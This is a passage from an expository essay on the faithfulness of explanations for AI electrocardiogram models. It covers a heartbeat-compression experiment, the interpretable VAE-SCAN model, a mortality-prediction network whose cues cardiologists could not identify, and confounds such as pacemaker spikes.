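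Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, ran a large test in which they removed fine detail rather than a region marked by experts. They reduced each patient's typical heartbeat to 80 numbers and rebuilt the heartbeat from them. The rebuilt heartbeats looked almost identical to the originals but lacked rare features and small, fast fluctuations.

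| Input to a newly trained ResNet | Average error for age | AUROC for sex | AUROC for death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original typical heartbeat | 7.60 years | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Rebuilt heartbeat | 8.33 years | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The average loss was 5.2% with retraining. When Patlatzoglou and colleagues instead gave the rebuilt heartbeats to the network trained on the originals, the average loss was 9.2%. Some of the larger loss may reflect the unfamiliar input, and some may reflect missing detail that retraining can compensate for. A perturbation test without retraining would not have separated these effects.

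Patlatzoglou and colleagues consider explainers applied to already trained models unreliable, and prefer models that people can interpret directly. Their model, VAE-SCAN, produces drawings of how the average heartbeat changes with age or risk of death. It largely avoids the third link, because the drawings come from the model itself. But its AUROC for death within five years is 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the ResNet, so a doctor would get an explanation of a different and much less accurate model. Patlatzoglou and colleagues also treat the drawings' agreement with known signs of heart disease as support for the model, which is again an argument from plausibility.

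### When the map is right and the expert is not

A faithful map can differ from an expert's annotations because the model uses a pattern the expert doesn't know about. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019) describes a likely case. A network predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.847, better than a model that used 39 standard clinical features. It remained accurate on electrocardiograms that cardiologists had read as normal. After studying 240 pairs of examples, cardiologists still could not generally see what the network had used.

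No cardiologist could have marked the relevant region for this task in advance. A faithful map would have scored badly against any region they guessed, so choosing the explainer that best matched their guess would have hidden the discovery.

However, device noise or a bad explainer would produce the same low score. Pahde and colleagues note that unusual behaviour in a model can be clinically valid, and they want experts to inspect it. But an expert's opinion after seeing the map is weak evidence, so the claim that the behaviour is valid needs a test on new data.

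A researcher could study the first landing spike, which surprised the biomechanics expert, without a classifier or a saliency map. They could recruit new volunteers, use another sensor, and measure the spike's height and width in good landings and stumbles. If the spike again differs between the two, the expert's region was incomplete. To check whether the classifier uses this difference, the researcher could then replace the first spike of a stumble with that of a good landing and see whether the output changes.

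The mortality network is harder to check because nobody can yet describe what it uses. It would have to stay accurate at hospitals with different devices and kinds of patients, and reversing the links with device, age and year of recording would show how much it depends on them. An interpretable model such as VAE-SCAN can help identify the pattern. For risk of death, it mostly drew signs that cardiologists already know, such as broad QRS complexes and flattened T waves. It can't draw the fine detail that its compression discards, which could well include an unknown sign.

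Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that the lost detail might include faint muscle activity, which could be linked to the outcome by accident, or the sharp spikes of a pacemaker. Because people with pacemakers have heart disease, the spikes may well help to predict death, but they come from a device, and a cardiologist would learn nothing new from them. An expert who had marked only the natural waves of the heartbeat would have left the spikes out.
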